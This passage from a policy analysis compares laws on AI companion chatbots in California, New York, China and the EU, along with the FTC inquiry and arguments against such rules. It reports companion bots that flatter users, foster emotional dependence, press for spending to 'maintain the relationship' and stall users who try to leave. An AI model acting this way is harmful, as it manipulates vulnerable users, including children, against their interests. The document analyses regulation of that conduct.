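|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | November 2025 | All users | $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | All users, with extra rules for known minors | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if greater |
| China's interim measures | 15 July 2026 | All users, with extra rules for minors | 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) and closure of the service |
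| New York S9051-B | 1 January 2027 | Under-18s and anyone whose age is unchecked | $25,000 per violation |
| California SB 1119 | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | Under-18s | $15,000 per affected child |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | All consumers | 6% of worldwide turnover |

Twelve American states have passed companion bot laws, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii already apply. Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington follow in 2027. New York's second law starts on 1 January 2027 according to the bill, though a news report mentioned in Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) gives 1 June.

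### Disclosure and crisis protocols

All twelve states require operators to tell users they are talking to an AI and to refer those who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. New York's first law also requires a reminder at least once a day and in any chat longer than three hours, for adults as well as children, according to the New York State Senate. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is milder, because it requires this disclosure for all users the operator knows are minors, but for others only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. Operators must also publish their crisis protocols and, from July 2027, report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

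These duties probably cost operators little revenue. Most companion users already know they are talking to software, and Chen and Hiniker's participants knew this and still formed relationships that lasted for months. A crisis referral may interrupt a conversation that a metered app could have charged for, but an operator without a working protocol risks losing far more in court. Mills (2026) reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms and a €5 million Italian privacy fine against Replika in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*.

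### Age checks

California's governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. It requires operators either to find out each user's age or to treat everyone as a child. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a phone's operating system will record the user's age at set-up and pass the app one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. If someone uses a web browser, the operator may need another method, such as estimating age from a face. Under the state's draft regulations, the operator cannot simply ask users their age.

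An operator that keeps children out avoids nearly all of SB 1119's other duties. New York's second law has a similar effect, because an operator must check that a person is an adult before offering them the forbidden features. Operators that earn little from minors may therefore find it cheapest to exclude them, as games companies can under Brazil's loot box law.

Character.AI restricted minors before either law passed. In October 2025 it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November and would be limited to two hours a day until then. Its chief executive said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of users, based on self-reported ages. The revenue figures from its later bankruptcy do not isolate the effect of this change. If the restriction caused a tenth of users to leave, and those users had brought in average revenue, monthly revenue without it would have been about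 $5.9 million rather than $5.3 million. That would still not have covered the $7 million computing bill, which would have been higher with more users.

Such a restriction is easier to announce than to enforce. A Chinese state-media commentary, Huanqiu's *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务* (2026), criticises several companies for promising to limit open-ended chat for minors without requiring identity checks, which it says made the limits easy for teenagers to get round.

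### Conversations that operators must prevent

An earlier version of SB 243 would have restricted efforts to increase adults' engagement too. The California Assembly's *SB 243*, an analysis of the bill as of July 2025, describes a clause requiring operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions" or encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Chai trained its models to make users more likely to write back, so this clause could have directly affected its training.

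The final law contains no such clause. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) notes that the Assembly's amendments "significantly narrow" the bill. Late changes also replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and the California Legislature records that the bill lost some supporters because of the amendments.

SB 1119 restores some of these restrictions for children. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site, requires reasonable measures to stop a companion from:

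- asking for gifts, in-app purchases or other spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship";
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently;
- expressing romantic interest, or claiming a special understanding of the child;
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support;
- flattering the child excessively, or claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion.

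The law also restricts advertising during chats, but only the first item above concerns what a character may ask the child to spend. It would cover a character who threatens to leave unless the child buys credits, but probably not a plain notice offering 100 more messages for $2, even in the middle of an argument. The BIMOBIMO user who ran out of messages while winning back her AI boyfriend did not describe him asking for money, so this clause might not protect a child in her position.

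New York's second law goes much further. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines twelve categories of "unsafe AI companion features", which fall into six groups:

- **Pretending to be a person.** The chatbot may not suggest that it is human, alive or has emotions, claim a personal, professional or authority role, or deceive minors about being a machine.
- **Emotional behaviour.** It may not express personal opinions or make emotional appeals, flatter the user, or ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings.
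- **Memory.** It may not use health information or personal matters that it learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.
- **Harmful content.** It may not promote self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, encourage secrecy or isolation, or produce sexual content.
- **Engagement.** It may not produce replies that optimise engagement in a way that overrides its safety guardrails.
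- **Other companionship features.** The attorney general may add further features that simulate a relationship or deceive minors.

The law comes close to banning companion apps for minors, because a character that cannot claim to be a friend, express an opinion or remember past conversations is hardly a companion. Its category on engagement still lets operators train for longer conversations as long as this does not override their guardrails, so it does little to restrict operators with few guardrails.

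Ten of the twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared give minors extra protection. They find that these laws generally require reasonable measures against emotional dependency and against manipulative engagement, such as points or rewards, though SB 243 does not require both. Connecticut bars an operator from offering minors a companion chatbot if the operator could foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. A ban on rewards could affect the free currency that Replika, Linky and Paradot give users each day. Those rewards bring people back the next day, so removing them would probably reduce retention more than it would shorten conversations.

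China's rules protect adults as well. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that operators may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence and damage their real relationships. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives. When any user asks to leave, by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the operator must stop the service promptly and may not prolong the conversation to delay them.

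That last rule directly covers the companion replies De Freitas and colleagues found when testers said goodbye. Following it should also cost operators little, since those replies bring in very little money.

### Limits on time and memory

From July 2027, SB 1119 will by default limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots. Only a parent can change these limits. A child who sends two messages a minute at 2 cents each could still spend $4.80 a day, or $144 in a 30-day month. The average paying user of Talkie and Xingye spends far less, so the limit would affect only the revenue from exceptionally heavy users. A child who reaches the limit could also switch to another operator's app.

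Reminders are weaker than limits. China requires one after every two hours of continuous use, but the average Maoxiang user spends less than 15 minutes a day in the app. SB 243 requires one every three hours for known minors, and a metered app could charge $7.20 in that time. Both reminders are based on time, whereas British text chat services must notify users after every £10 they spend.

From January to July 2027, California will also have no rule requiring operators to tell children to take a break, going by the wording of two laws. SB 1119 removes SB 243's rules for minors in January, but its own time limits and other protections do not start until July.

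Rules on memory may cost operators more revenue than rules on reminders. SB 1119 switches off a companion's long-term memory for children by default, although those aged 16 and 17 can return to stored conversations. Some apps charge for memory features, as Paradot does when it asks users to upgrade to view what their character remembers. If MiniMax is right that keeping users long term depends on a stable emotional connection, a character that starts afresh each day would also lose subscribers.

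### What operators may train on

China comes closest to regulating what operators train their models to do. Article 10 of its measures bars operators from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service, according to City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 16 bars them from training on sensitive personal information from users' conversations without separate consent. Companion conversations are often about health, sex and relationships, so this could remove much of the data that operators use for engagement training.

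SB 1119 restricts training on children's data less explicitly. An operator may use a child's personal information only as far as necessary to provide or maintain a service the child requested, protect safety or obey the law. Training a reward model to lengthen children's conversations seems hard to justify on those grounds, though an operator could argue that improving the model is part of maintaining the service. New York's attorney general can ask a court to order an operator to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Losing a model that took months to train could cost a company far more than a $25,000 penalty.

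An operator could obey all these rules and still choose its models by revenue. It can compare models in an A/B test using only the total payments from each group of users, without reading their conversations. An operator that tests 100 models a week and keeps those that earn most could end up with addictive models without making addiction a goal. Chinese regulators could still look for the results, because operators must submit a safety assessment once they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover how long people use the service, but it need not cover how much they spend.

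### Prices and spending

China's measures give parents a way to restrict what their children buy. For adults, the closest protections are a ban on manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, and a duty to intervene when the operator discovers that a user faces a major financial loss. The measures do not define "major". The Maoxiang user who spent nearly 1,000 yuan in three months would probably not qualify, but someone who had borrowed heavily to buy credits might.

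The Chinese fines are small. Talkie and Xingye together earned about $69,000 a day in the first nine months of 2025, so the maximum fine would be less than half a day's revenue. The regulators' power to suspend new registrations or close a service is a much greater threat, if they use it. Belgium's loot box ban also had serious penalties, but most of the highest-grossing games ignored it.

A negligent violation of California's SB 1119 can carry a penalty of $5,000 per child affected, so one that affected 1,000 children could cost $5 million, almost a month of Character.AI's revenue. Families can also sue for actual harm, but a financial loss has to exceed $1,000 per child. At 2 cents a message, a child who stayed within the default limit would take about 208 days to spend that much.

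Along with the rules on in-game currencies and loot boxes, the Digital Fairness Act would give users in Europe a way to turn off addictive features. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) gives endless scrolling and pop-ups that encourage extra purchases as examples. An offer of more credits mid-conversation resembles such a pop-up. It is less clear whether a character's habit of ending every message with a question would count as a feature users could turn off.

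The newspaper lists games and social media among the services that the Act would cover but does not mention companion apps. The Act would probably still cover them because, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains, it would also restate the EU's general law on unfair commercial practices. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the proposal adequately protects people from AI agents and personalised prices. The text is not final, so its treatment of companion apps could change.

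### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has asked companies directly about the connection between engagement and income. In September 2025 it sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI's parent company, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, using a power meant for research rather than prosecution. FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) asks each company for:

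- the price of every companion product and the date of each change;
- monthly revenue from each source, broken down by users' age group;
- any link the company has drawn between its income and measures of use;
- plans to make chats longer or more frequent;
- the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of the minutes users spend in the app.

If a company had changed its prices, the FTC could compare use before and after, much as AOL's switch to a flat fee allowed. It could also see whether staff had discussed how longer chats affect revenue. The FTC asks how use varies between people but not how spending does, so the answers might not identify heavy spenders. The inquiry also leaves out Chai, MiniMax and Replika's owner, which are more typical of companies that depend on companions for income.

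The companies had 45 days to reply, but the FTC does not appear to have published any findings. It can report confidential business figures only in aggregate or without names, so even a published study might not show how each company's pricing relates to its users' behaviour. The subpoenas the FTC sent to Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026 are part of a separate investigation into safety incidents, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026).

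### App stores and payment companies

An app store can act faster than a regulator, and an operator removed from one loses most of its new customers. Apple removed Talkie in 2026 over sexual content and reviewed Chai the same year. China requires app stores to verify that a companion app has completed its safety assessment, and to refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules.

Payment companies have similar power to app stores. In July 2025 Valve removed some adult games from its shop, Steam, to comply with its payment processors' rules. Like Apple's removal of Talkie, that decision concerned sexual content. App stores and payment companies don't have much financial reason to limit spending on credits, because app stores usually take a commission on in-app purchases and payment companies charge fees for processing them.

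### The case against regulating companions

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the engagement clause in the earlier version of SB 243. It argued to the legislature that the clause restricted speech and that nobody had shown chatbot addiction to be serious enough to justify restricting what adults could experience. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) also criticises the "addiction" narrative and compulsory time limits, and prefers parental controls, digital literacy and more research.

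They are right that there is still little evidence on how common compulsive use is. But the law can help adults while respecting their choices. In Allcott and colleagues' social media experiment, most people who were offered a tool for limiting their own use made real use of it. A law could require companion apps to offer a similar tool, or to display prices in ordinary money, without restricting what a character may say. SB 1119 also meets part of Ambrose's objection, since parents can change its time limits.

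The California Assembly's bill analysis, *SB 1119*, records an objection from the American Innovators Network that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups. The final law exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from independent audits until 2032. Chai, which reports annual revenue of just over $100 million, and MiniMax, which had revenue of $79 million in 2025, are far below that threshold. Until then, the audits will apply mainly to large technology companies, not to specialised companion apps that sell credits. Smaller operators that admit children must still assess risks and follow the other rules.

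Age checks also create a privacy problem for adults, who may not want to show ID to a company that stores their most intimate conversations. Ambrose would rather let parents mark a child's device, so apps could recognise children without collecting more information from everyone. California's age brackets work somewhat like this on phones. New York requires operators to delete age-check data immediately, unless another law requires them to keep it. Operators there must also offer at least one method that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. These rules reduce the risk, but users still have to trust the operator to follow them.

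A broad law can also take away useful products. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* warned that an earlier version of the New York bill would cover homework tutors, accessibility tools and coding assistants. The final law exempts tools for customer service, research and technical help, but in most cases only if they cannot discuss anything else. The law may still cover a homework tutor that can also chat about a pupil's weekend. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asks where the line falls between ordinary responsiveness and prohibited behaviour.

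Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state Assembly, answered such criticism by pointing to the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family blames his conversations with ChatGPT. His argument supports strict rules on self-harm more clearly than it supports a ban on chatbots expressing opinions or remembering a child's worries from the day before. Some lonely teenagers may lose a companion that helped them. The law still lets a chatbot respond when a child mentions feeling sad, but the chatbot could not ask about that sadness the next day.
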